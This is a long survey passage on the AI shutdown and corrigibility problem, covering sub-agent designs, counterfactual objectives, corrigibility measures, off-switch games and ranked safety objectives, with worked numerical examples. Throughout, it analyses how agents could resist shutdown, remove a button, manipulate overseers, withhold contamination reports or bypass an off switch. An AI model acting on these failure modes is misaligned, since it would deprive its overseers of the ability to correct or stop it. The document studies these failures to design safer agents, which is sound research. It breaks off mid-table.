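- E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

where u₁ is the utility function for the ordinary task and u₂ the one for shutdown. The sub-agents must agree on every action, and if either vetoes a proposal, the agent takes a default action instead.

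Each sub-agent plans as if it were certain of the button's state, so it will agree to obey the other in the case it rules out. Once the agent can see whether anyone has pressed the button, the sub-agent that assumed the correct state takes full control. Until then, each can protect itself by vetoing the other's plans. If the task sub-agent proposes building a successor that would resist shutdown, the other sub-agent vetoes the plan because it expects that the button will be pressed and the successor will ignore it. This addresses the failure on the building site, where the agent with the correction term left out the halting code.

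However, neither sub-agent protects the button. Both expect it to end up in the state they assume even if someone removes it. Wentworth confirmed this in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, where he hoped that the task sub-agent wouldn't bother to remove a button it never expects anyone to press. According to the post, the agent also wouldn't particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect. tailcalled's agent has a reason to avoid both outcomes, because people who want a shutdown must be able to get one.

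The veto can also block sensible plans. In one commenter's example, doing nothing yields 0 at every step, while an investment yields −1 at the first step and 10 at each step after that. A sub-agent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step expects only the loss. Wentworth replied that this sub-agent's utility function need not count the loss. But if doing nothing already maximizes u₂, the shutdown sub-agent can veto everything else. Designers therefore need a default action that is safe but that both sub-agents would want to improve on.

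They also have to decide how the two sub-agents negotiate. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* tries a standard rule, which chooses the plan with the highest expected product of the two utilities. Under this rule, the combined agent still has reasons to cause or prevent a button press, as in the 2015 theorems. The post does not claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell, because its sub-agents don't use the interventions they propose.

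Jessica Taylor objected that the agent would bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a person presses it. Wentworth suggested adding a third sub-agent with an accurate model of the world, whose only goal would be to win bets against the other two. This might correct the agent's odds, but he could not say whether it would also restore the agent's incentive to influence the button.

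Extending the design to richer instructions would require one sub-agent for every combination of instructions. Ten yes-or-no instructions would need 1,024 sub-agents, each with a veto. If each independently vetoed one proposal in a hundred, only about one proposal in 30,000 would pass them all. Another commenter pointed out that the sub-agents might be very similar, for example if they differed only slightly in when they expected the button to be pressed. They would then tend to veto the same proposals, which makes the design more promising for a single button than for a long list of unrelated requests.

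## How much feedback the counterfactual method can carry (since December 2021)

A designer can extend tailcalled's objective, B_s + V_f, to richer instructions than "stop" by adding a term for each wish people might have. In the post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (December 2021), tailcalled argued that this works badly once people give the agent more than a little feedback. The argument builds on Soares's objection that real people react to the agent, unlike the people in training.

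The original objective also left open when and how people come to want a shutdown. The sequel averages over many possibilities:

U = E[B_s] over s in S + E[V_f] over f in F

Here S is a range of scripts in which people try to stop the agent, perhaps at once or after an hour, and F is a range of scripts in which they never try. Each script plays out the same way whatever the agent does.

### Dinner guests who follow a script

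tailcalled's example is an agent that arranges the food for a meetup. In each training episode:

1. the training program picks a food at random, such as pizza, chili con carne or a vegetable stir-fry;
2. the simulated guests say at random moments that they want this food, and give random reasons;
3. the agent earns a reward if the guests get this food.

The agent can't see which food the program picked, so it has to listen to the guests to find out. It has no reason to talk them into pizza, because its suggestions never change what they want or which food earns the reward. tailcalled describes the agent as looking for people's "True Inner Preference", which the agent assumes is independent of anything it does.

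At a real meetup, the agent might suggest beef and immediately hear from a guest who thinks eating beef is wrong. One such objection could be a coincidence, but if guests keep objecting right after its suggestions, they are more likely reacting to the agent. In that case, what they say depends on its suggestions and not on a food that a program picked in advance. Their words are then no longer evidence about what earns the reward, and that evidence was the agent's only reason to respect them.

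A human caterer who heard the objection would still learn that this guest doesn't want beef. The agent has no use for that fact, because its reward depends on a training program's choice, and no program made such a choice at the real meetup.

### Six objections

This can happen quickly. Suppose a scripted guest happens to object right after a suggestion one time in ten, while a real guest objects to an unwelcome suggestion nine times in ten. Each such objection provides about 3.2 bits of evidence that guests react to the agent, because it multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

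Suppose also that the agent leaves training believing there is only a one in 500,000 chance that guests react to it. Six objections in a row multiply the odds by 9⁶ = 531,441, so the agent now thinks it slightly more likely than not that they do. An unwelcome suggestion that nobody objects to divides the odds by nine. Because this sometimes happens, the agent needs about seven or eight unwelcome suggestions on average to get there, which could easily come up in planning a single dinner.

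A stronger initial belief helps surprisingly little. The number of objections needed is roughly

log(initial odds against a reaction) / log(how much each objection multiplies the odds)

so an agent that starts at one in 250 billion changes its mind after twelve objections instead of six.

The stop button avoids most of this problem because the agent shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if that person then changes their mind. With the same numbers, one alarmed overseer raises the probability from one in 500,000 to about one in 56,000, and then the agent stops. tailcalled therefore thought the method was probably still fine for a stop button under some conditions. One condition is presumably that the agent doesn't remember earlier shutdowns. If its overseers restarted it each time with its memory intact, the sixth shutdown would provide as much evidence as the sixth objection.

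When people send information matters more than how many bits they send. If the guests choose one of 1,024 menus on a form before the agent has said or done anything, they convey ten bits about their wishes and no evidence that they react to the agent. Feedback on the agent's own behaviour does leak this evidence, but people need to give such feedback because they can't foresee every mistake when they fill in the form.

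### Why training doesn't rule this out

In the comments on *Stop button*, tailcalled had argued that an agent might never draw this conclusion. A neural network could learn the general rule that people react to what others do, and it has plenty of room for connections that cancel the rule for the wishes that the scripts control. tailcalled added that most people seem untroubled by such exceptions, and that current training methods don't push a network toward a deeper explanation.

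According to the sequel, this might happen, but the exception would probably not be strong enough. An agent that deals with people has to predict them, and some of their behaviour, such as personality quirks, is predictable only from what they have done before. The agent will therefore learn to draw conclusions about individuals from their past behaviour. Training may make it reluctant to do so for wishes about food, but enough evidence could overcome this reluctance. The amount needed depends on how heavily training penalises the agent for drawing these conclusions too early.

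In training, the scripts sometimes by chance produce objections right after the agent's suggestions. An agent that mistakes these for reactions and stops listening will lose reward, but long runs of coincidences are rare. The table continues the constructed example and assumes that an agent loses 100 when it wrongly stops listening.

| Objections in a row before the agent stops listening | How often chance produces them in training | Average loss in training | How often real guests produce them |
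|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 53% |

An agent that stops listening after three objections loses only 0.1 on average in training, so training barely distinguishes it from one that always listens. But if it makes three unwelcome suggestions to real guests, it will stop listening 73 percent of the time.

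tailcalled draws a general rule from this. The situations in training should have the same statistical properties as the real one, and nothing that really happens should look like an astronomical coincidence by the standards of training. Otherwise an agent can score almost perfectly in training and behave completely differently in reality.

A situation's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is out of distribution, as an example from the earlier exchange shows. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, thirty heads in a row is more likely than any other single sequence of thirty tosses. Yet someone who estimates the coin's bias from its tosses would do well on nearly all sequences but badly on this one, because they would conclude that the coin always lands heads.

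### Whether a capable agent would notice

Soares expected a capable agent to notice during training that ordinary physics explains everything it observes except people's wishes about shutdown, and to suspect that some outside force was controlling those wishes. When it later met people whose wishes did respond to events, it would take this as one of many signs that it had left training. He imagined that it might then prevent a shutdown while it waited for the force to return, or pursue whatever fragments of its goals still made sense.

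tailcalled knew of no proof that capable agents look for this kind of consistency. In the simulated world, it is simply true that people's wishes about shutdown don't depend on the agent, so an agent that is very good at understanding that world should be worse at understanding the corresponding part of the real one. But tailcalled accepted that this defence is weaker for an agent that keeps learning about individual people after training.

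Two theorems bear only indirectly on this disagreement. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide range of interventions on that environment. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the optimum. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices alone, by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding the proportions at which the best choice changes.

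One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A doctor who can assess these patients well without retraining must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another. By the same reasoning, an agent that served people well in many changed circumstances would presumably know what causes them to object.

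But the theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, such as diagnoses or forecasts. It therefore doesn't cover the agent's influence on what people want, which is the subject of the leak argument. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do influence the environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs, but they haven't proved this. They also note that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data contain too little information to identify one. Scripted guests provide no examples of people reacting to the agent. As tailcalled acknowledged, though, an agent that had also learned from other data how people react to one another could still work out how they would react to it.

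The later theorem does allow the agent to influence its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal consisting of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

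√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a real guest objects to an unwelcome suggestion with probability P = 0.9, and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to five steps. The error in the estimate of P is then at most √(0.18 / 3.6) ≈ 0.22, so the estimate is at least 0.68. This is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, the probability that a scripted guest objects.

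Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change, conditions that real dinner guests don't meet.

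Both results are about the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that is competent only among scripted guests would encode the script. The theorems therefore support Soares's view only for an agent that is also good at pursuing long-term goals among real people. But most designers want that kind of agent, and they can hardly expect it to stay ignorant of how people respond to it. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses this model to plan. An agent could therefore encode the fact that guests react to it without ever acting on that fact.

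### Attempts to stop the leak

tailcalled considered scoring the agent by its worst result over all the scripts instead of its average. This would make rare coincidences count. An agent that stops listening after three objections has an average of 99.9 out of 100 in the example, but a worst result of 0. The trouble is that the worst cases tend to be extreme and unhelpful. If one script asks for a food that no shop in town sells, every policy scores 0 in its worst case, and the designer can no longer tell a good policy from a bad one.

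Another option is to make the scripts more like real life. If scripted guests objected after half of all suggestions instead of a tenth, each suggestion to real guests would provide about 0.5 bits of evidence on average instead of 2.5. The agent would need about 36 unwelcome suggestions, instead of seven or eight, to change its mind. This delays the problem without solving it. Removing the difference altogether would require simulated guests who object when, and because, the agent makes an unwelcome suggestion. The agent would then control at least the timing of their objections, and could delay them by keeping quiet about its plans. tailcalled described this as "an absolute no-go" and thought that counterfactuals that leave the agent some control would be very brittle.

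tailcalled's main hope was to combine realistic reactions with myopia, so that the agent would meet people who react to it but gain nothing by changing their reactions. The objective u(x, y) takes two policies. The first, x, is the one under evaluation, and the second, y, is the one that people react to. For the stop button, the designer would first simulate how people respond to y. The designer would then alter their behaviour slightly, so that they try to press the button in one version, s(y), and never try in the other, f(y). The score is

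u(x, y) = B for policy x with people behaving as in s(y) + V for policy x with people behaving as in f(y)

Training improves x while holding y at the agent's current policy, then updates y to match. It has succeeded when the policy π is the best response to people who are reacting to π:

u(π, π) = max over p of u(p, π)

Taylor and Olah had required the same of their agent, which could know exactly how it influenced the button and still gain nothing from influencing it. If this also worked for tailcalled's agent, learning that people react to it would no longer undermine its good behaviour.

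tailcalled found myopia hard to trust, however, because a step of training can make the policy worse by its own objective, and training may go back and forth forever. In Taylor and Olah's game with four actions, for example, an agent that always switched to its best response would alternate between shutting down and making ten paperclips.

To avoid this, tailcalled considered a transformed objective:

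u\*(π) = u(π, π) − max over p of u(p, π)

This measures how far a policy falls short of the best response to the people it produces. It is never above 0, and it equals 0 exactly when the policy is its own best response. In the paperclip game, always shutting down scores 0 − 10 = −10, and so does always making ten paperclips. Doing each half the time scores 5 − 5 = 0, so maximising u\* gives the solution that Taylor and Olah found.

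tailcalled worried that the transformation changes the problem, because training now adjusts both policies at once. An example with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose that an honest policy scores 90 with people who could have yielded 95, so its u\* is −5. A manipulative policy confuses people so much that no policy could score more than 61 with them, and it scores 60. Its u\* is −1, so training prefers it to the honest policy, even though it does worse. A policy with a u\* of exactly 0 would beat both, but real training may never find one. The same manoeuvre would bring back the incentive to influence people that myopia was supposed to remove.

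Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state need not encode a model of its environment. This doesn't show that an agent with tailcalled's version of myopia would lack such a model, because it would ignore only its effect on people's wishes and might still plan many steps ahead to achieve V.

tailcalled planned to keep working on the transformed objective for lack of better ideas. The post's conclusion is that nothing so far seems scalable, and that counterfactuals about what people want are probably necessary for corrigibility but need at least one unrelated idea that nobody has found yet.

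### Measures that reward a wide channel

The leak argument suggests giving the agent little feedback, but some researchers have defined corrigibility by how much people can change an agent. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a measure in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). It is the maximum mutual information between the policy a person follows now and the policy the AI follows n steps later:

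C = max over p of I(person's policy now; AI's policy after n steps)

Here p is any probability distribution over the policies the person can think of. If the person can reliably install any of eight policies in the AI, C is 3 bits. If the AI disables the person first, C is 0. An AI whose fixed policy is to copy the person's movements also scores 0, because the person changes the AI's actions but not its policy.

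In Turner's illustration, a person and an AI decide whether to paint the walls of a room red or blue. The person can reprogram the AI from a terminal unless the AI disables the terminal, forces a colour or manipulates the person. If the person can either leave the AI's blue-painting policy in place or install a red-painting one, C is 1 bit. If manipulation blocks the installation half the time, C falls to about 0.32 bits. Honest persuasion doesn't lower C, since the person could still decide to ignore it. Turner gives the example of someone who hears true facts about red and blue shoes, then buys whichever colour they prefer. If an AI can get them to buy the red pair even if they prefer blue, it has manipulated them.

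The measure counts how many changes people can make, whether or not they are useful. One commenter imagined that an AI could have 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. The AI would score about 100 bits if people had complete control over which good policy it followed, but about 166 if they had complete control over which bad policy it followed. The AI could even score well by doing the opposite of whatever people asked, because their instructions would still determine its policy. Turner also noted that an AI would score well if it killed the person just before making the change they had requested.

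tailcalled's comment on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes what an AI might do if it tried to maximise this quantity. It could lock someone in a box with a computer that gives them complete control over the AI, provided they know the password. It could also offer to do whatever people ask once they enter its torture chamber. Because the measure takes a maximum over the person's possible policies, it gives full credit for options that nobody would choose. The AI would also have a reason to offer changes that don't matter, such as how it behaves in situations that never arise, since a more important change might stop it from offering further ones. Turner replied that the post only describes one aspect of corrigibility and doesn't propose a solution. The post itself calls the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

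Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to deal with manipulation directly. In *0. CAST* (2024), he introduced "Corrigibility as Singular Target", a plan to build an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. His formal measure starts from a person's power, meaning how much better the world turns out for them when they act on their own values than when they act on someone else's:

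power = E[v(outcome) if the action follows from v] − E[v(outcome) if the action follows from v′]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In both terms, anything in the world that responds directly to the person's values, such as a mind-reading servant, responds to v′.

Harms gives the example of a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70 percent of the time, and each of the other foods 15 percent of the time, her expected value is 44.5. If her orders came from random values instead, it would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never make mistakes, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, her power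 is 0, even though she always gets pizza, because nothing she does makes a difference.

The full measure multiplies how much the AI increases people's power by how similar their values remain to what they would have been had the AI done nothing. The similarity factor is meant to discourage brainwashing, but Harms admitted that it would also discourage the AI from teaching anyone the history of philosophy. Neither his measure nor Turner's requires the AI to believe that people ignore it, so further feedback would not expose a false belief like the one tailcalled's agent relies on.

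A year later, Harms reported that subtracting the second term creates a serious flaw. In that term, the person's action always matches the values that the rest of the world responds to, while in the first term they usually differ. A powerful enough AI can tell these cases apart and raise its score by making the outcome terrible when action and values match. Suppose a world that suits a person's own values is worth 100 to them, one that suits somebody else's is worth 0 on average, and a ruined world is worth −100. An AI that always obeys scores 100 − 0 = 100. One that obeys when action and values differ, and ruins the world when they match, scores 100 − (−100) = 200. Real people's actions usually match their values, so this AI would ruin the real world. Harms recommended discarding the formula but still favoured corrigibility as an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded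 in October 2025, he said that essentially no one had tested the idea in practice.

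## What control requires beyond indifference (2023 to 2025)

Turner's and Harms's measures describe how far people can change an agent, but an overseer also has to know when to change it. An agent might obey every button press and still leave its overseer unaware of any reason to press the button. Carey and Everitt therefore define control by how the agent and the overseer behave together.

In their model, the agent first acts in a way that may affect the overseer. The overseer then decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent decides how to respond. A separate variable records whether the agent and any other agents it has built stop, so the model covers the delegation problem that tailcalled set aside. The overseer's utility is 0 for a neutral outcome.

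### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if an intervention makes the overseer request a shutdown, the agent and everything it has built stop with probability 1. The agent must therefore obey even requests that the overseer would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it. They may also request one needlessly. The agent must behave in a way that makes the overseer's vigilance certain.
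- **Caution:** stopping the agent would leave the overseer with an expected utility of at least 0. Otherwise the agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant overseer would never stop it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent runs a town's water supply. Letting it continue is worth 10 when it works well, which is 70 percent of the time, and −40 when it contaminates the water, which is the other 30 percent. Stopping it is worth 0 because the town can go back to its old pumps.

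| What goes wrong | Utility when the agent works well | Utility when it contaminates the water | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| The agent ignores requests to stop | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| The overseer never asks it to stop | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| The agent has dismantled the old pumps, so stopping it is worth −30 | 10 | −30 | −2 |

In the last row, the agent is obedient and the overseer is vigilant, but the town would still have been better off without the agent.

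Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy always gives the overseer an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant overseer asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overseer therefore does at least as well as if they had always stopped the agent, and caution guarantees that always stopping it would give an expected utility of at least 0.

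This protects people from harm only on average, given what they can see. If the agent contaminates the water 10 percent of the time and the overseer can't tell when, continuing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. An overseer who never stops the agent then counts as vigilant, so the agent can meet all three conditions without reporting the contamination, even though reporting it would raise the expected utility to 9. Carey and Everitt also accept that a shutdown instructable agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant overseer could still prefer to let it continue.

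One way to test whether people are in control is to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Turner had called an agent *non-obstructive* if it would not get in people's way when they did. In Carey and Everitt's version, the overseer's values and requests change, and the agent must still leave the overseer at least as well off on average as a shutdown would. They prove that an agent passes this test for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Both conditions must hold with certainty because any lapse, however rare, would be disastrous under some values.

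An agent can fail this test even if it knows what people want. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, because it has worked out what the user really wants. The chatbot stops when it should, but if the user's only wish becomes to be obeyed, its expected utility for the user is −1, while shutting down would give 0.

### How earlier designs measure up

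Carey and Everitt compare four algorithms. One, causal indifference, is the equal-weights objective that Carey examined in 2018. Another, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has the agent maximise a person's utility while learning that utility from the person's behaviour.

| Algorithm | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, with the 2015 correction | The agent obeys the requests it actually receives, and the other two conditions hold | Indifference leaves the overseer vigilant, the agent's first action never makes obedience impossible, and shutdown is always harmless |
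| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | Indifference leaves the overseer vigilant and the agent cautious, and some obedient policy exists |
| CIRL | The agent stops when it should, but not necessarily because of a request | The agent knows the person's preferences and sees what they see, and the person never requests a needless shutdown |
| Constrained optimisation, the new algorithm | Full shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions, and the designer can check them |

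Causal indifference does better than utility indifference because it gives the agent a reason to stay able to shut down, as in the building-site example. But the proofs for both assume that an agent with no reason to influence its overseer will leave the overseer vigilant, which may not be true.

Suppose the agent that runs the water supply could send its overseer a report on contamination, but doing so would lower its task utility by 1. As in earlier examples, the task is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 5. An agent with the 2015 correction expects 99 if it sends the report and 100 if it doesn't. An agent with equal weights expects ½ × 99 + ½ × 5 = 52 with the report and 52.5 without it. Neither agent sends the report. Both would stop if the overseer pressed the button, but the overseer never gets the information about contamination that would give them a reason to press it.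 tailcalled's objective has the same gap, because it sets the overseer's wish by intervention, regardless of what the overseer has read.

Carey and Everitt's own counterexample involves active manipulation. A person wants a shutdown half the time. They ask for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation also raises the agent's ordinary reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever the person requests. The person's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 from a shutdown. Indifference does not prevent this because the manipulation changes the request as a side effect.

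A CIRL agent does care about the person's utility, but its safety depends on an accurate model of them. In another example, the agent manipulates a person, which may distort their report of which of three options they prefer. It then uses its model of the distortion to infer their true preference. The expected utility is above ⅔ if the model is right and −⅔ if it is wrong. An agent that left the person alone and followed their report would get ⅔ either way.

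The new algorithm maximises any given reward among the policies that are obedient, cautious and sure to keep the overseer vigilant, so its guarantee follows from the definition. However, vigilance and caution both depend on the overseer's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for corrigibility. The algorithm is therefore mainly useful as a precise target for other methods to approximate. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer to help them stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, since abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

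### When each side knows something different

CIRL is also the basis of the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or stop it. The assistant and the person share a payoff, but only the person knows whether the action is good. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 6 because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. The assistant waits because it is uncertain and the person is better informed. This result requires that the person is rational and knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that getting feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

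Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the last of these assumptions. In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

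| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they stop it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they approve it. The average payoff is 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, the person stops the assistant on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, the highest they can achieve. An assistant that fully shares the person's goals therefore bypasses the off switch half the time. Because it waits only for modern code, the person can also tell which code it has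 by whether it waits.

Garber and colleagues point out that avoiding shutdown can be a concern even when the assistant does it to maximise the person's own payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people want.

If the assistant could use a one-bit message to tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and always waiting would yield an average of 2. If the person instead told the assistant which system they had, the average would also be 2, but the assistant would never need to wait. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always waits if it can communicate everything it observes, and one in which it never waits if the person can communicate everything they observe.

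More communication can't lower the best shared payoff, because both sides can ignore the extra messages, but it can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues describe a family of games in which an assistant that can't communicate always waits. With two possible messages, it can wait only in rare situations and use the messages to distinguish those situations. With a third message, it can always wait again. Under the published payoffs, rarely waiting only ties with a policy of always waiting, but increasing one payoff by half breaks the tie.

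Restricting what the assistant sees can have the same effect. In another of their examples, an assistant can offer to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. All six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
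| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that can distinguish all three cases acts without asking only when there are many bugs. Otherwise it waits, and only novices approve. The average payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 ≈ 1.83. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it does best by waiting only when there are few bugs. The average payoff falls to (2 + 3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/6 ≈ 1.67, and an expert can no longer stop it when there are some bugs.

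These examples show that an agent that knows less doesn't always defer more. Limiting an agent's inputs is sure to make it defer more only if it ends up knowing nothing relevant that its overseer doesn't. Otherwise, a designer would have to check the effect on each task. Giving the overseer more information isn't sure to increase deference either, and Garber and colleagues give a case in which it makes the agent defer less. If the overseer also ignores what the agent's choice to defer reveals, more information can even lower their shared payoff, so an agent with the same goals as the overseer may have a reason to keep the overseer less informed.

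All these games last one round, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the dependence on who knows what by rewarding the assistant for waiting itself. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separately measured objectives, ranked as follows:

| Rank | Objective | Score |
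|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Preserving the switch | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in the expected value of a range of other goals |
| 5 | The task | The task's payoff, between −B and B |

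The weights, α₁ to α₅, must decrease and leave large enough gaps that success at the task can't make up for a violation:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

where c is the size of the smallest penalty for a harmful impact. If B is 1 and c is 0.5, for example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are sufficient.

In the file-deletion game, this agent waits whichever code it has, so if it can't send messages, the average payoff is 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that optimises the weighted sum always waits, leaves the switch as it was, says only true things and minimises its impact. It pursues the task only within these limits. The result holds no matter how knowledge is divided between the agent and the person.

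The agent doesn't need false beliefs about people, so learning how it affects their feedback doesn't weaken its reason to wait. But the truthfulness objective doesn't ensure that people learn what they need to know. An agent gets the full score if it stays silent or mentions only the facts most likely to win approval. The agent's only reason to volunteer a warning is that it might help with the task, which the designer may have specified badly. To prove that the agent benefits people, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is safe, as Carey and Everitt do in their theorem.

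A second theorem allows for errors. Let ε_ctrl be how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and ε_model the largest error in its estimate of the weighted sum. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a harmful impact in a single round is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.002, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2 percent. However, ε_model must cover the worst error in any possible situation, whereas tests on sample data usually measure average errors.

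Nayebi also extends the result to T rounds, in which the agent can create other agents that inherit the five objectives. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the probability of any violation is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × Σ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where ε₀ = 2γM/(1 − γ), M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, and every margin must be larger than ε₀. This last condition is very restrictive. The margin Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄, while M is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this doesn't help here because M grows too. With γ below 1/9, the last factor in the formula is also above 7,000 after only five rounds, so the errors would have to be tiny.

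The theorem's other guarantees are also weak. One covers gradual loss of control, measured from 0 to 1, but over ten rounds without a violation it guarantees only that the probability of this loss exceeding 0.5 is at most about 99 percent. Another guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if the agent achieves the highest possible task payoff in every safe situation. The single-round results are therefore much more informative than their extension to many rounds.

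The theorems also assume that nobody has changed the agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves only if the program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but this is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The result rules out a test that works for all agents, but it doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular agent is safe.

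Nayebi argues that checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, and that the check can keep the agent's code and users' data private. But an agent would pass even if someone had modified it to misbehave one step after the check ended.

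## Rewarding the agent as if it had refused correction, and tests on language models (2025 and 2026)

Nayebi's agent defers to people because its designer gives deference more weight than the task. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead makes almost any goal corrigible by changing how the agent's actions earn reward. Hudson first proposed this in October 2025 and revised the proposal in August 2026.

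In the main example, an agent has to reach a target tile on a small grid. It must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere switches these requests off. If the agent can refuse requests, it walks straight to the target and refuses any it gets. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent first makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, the agent keeps stepping back onto the tile until one comes. The designer wants the agent to walk straight to the target but stop if it gets a request.

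### Refusing at no cost

Hudson begins by letting the agent refuse updates, which are changes to its goal, including shutdown, that people send through a designated channel. Each action includes a single bit for accepting or refusing them. Refusing takes no effort and carries no penalty, so an agent that wants to keep its goal can resist through that bit and has no reason to spend effort disabling the button or misleading anyone.

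The next step removes the reason to refuse. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total reward, discounted for time, that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a in situation s, refused updates and went on pursuing that goal. The new reward is

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × i

where i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and δ is a small positive bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Since Q is the same whether it accepts or refuses, the bonus decides the matter.

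Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, the probability of a request is 0.9, the detour subtracts 2 and the bonus adds 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
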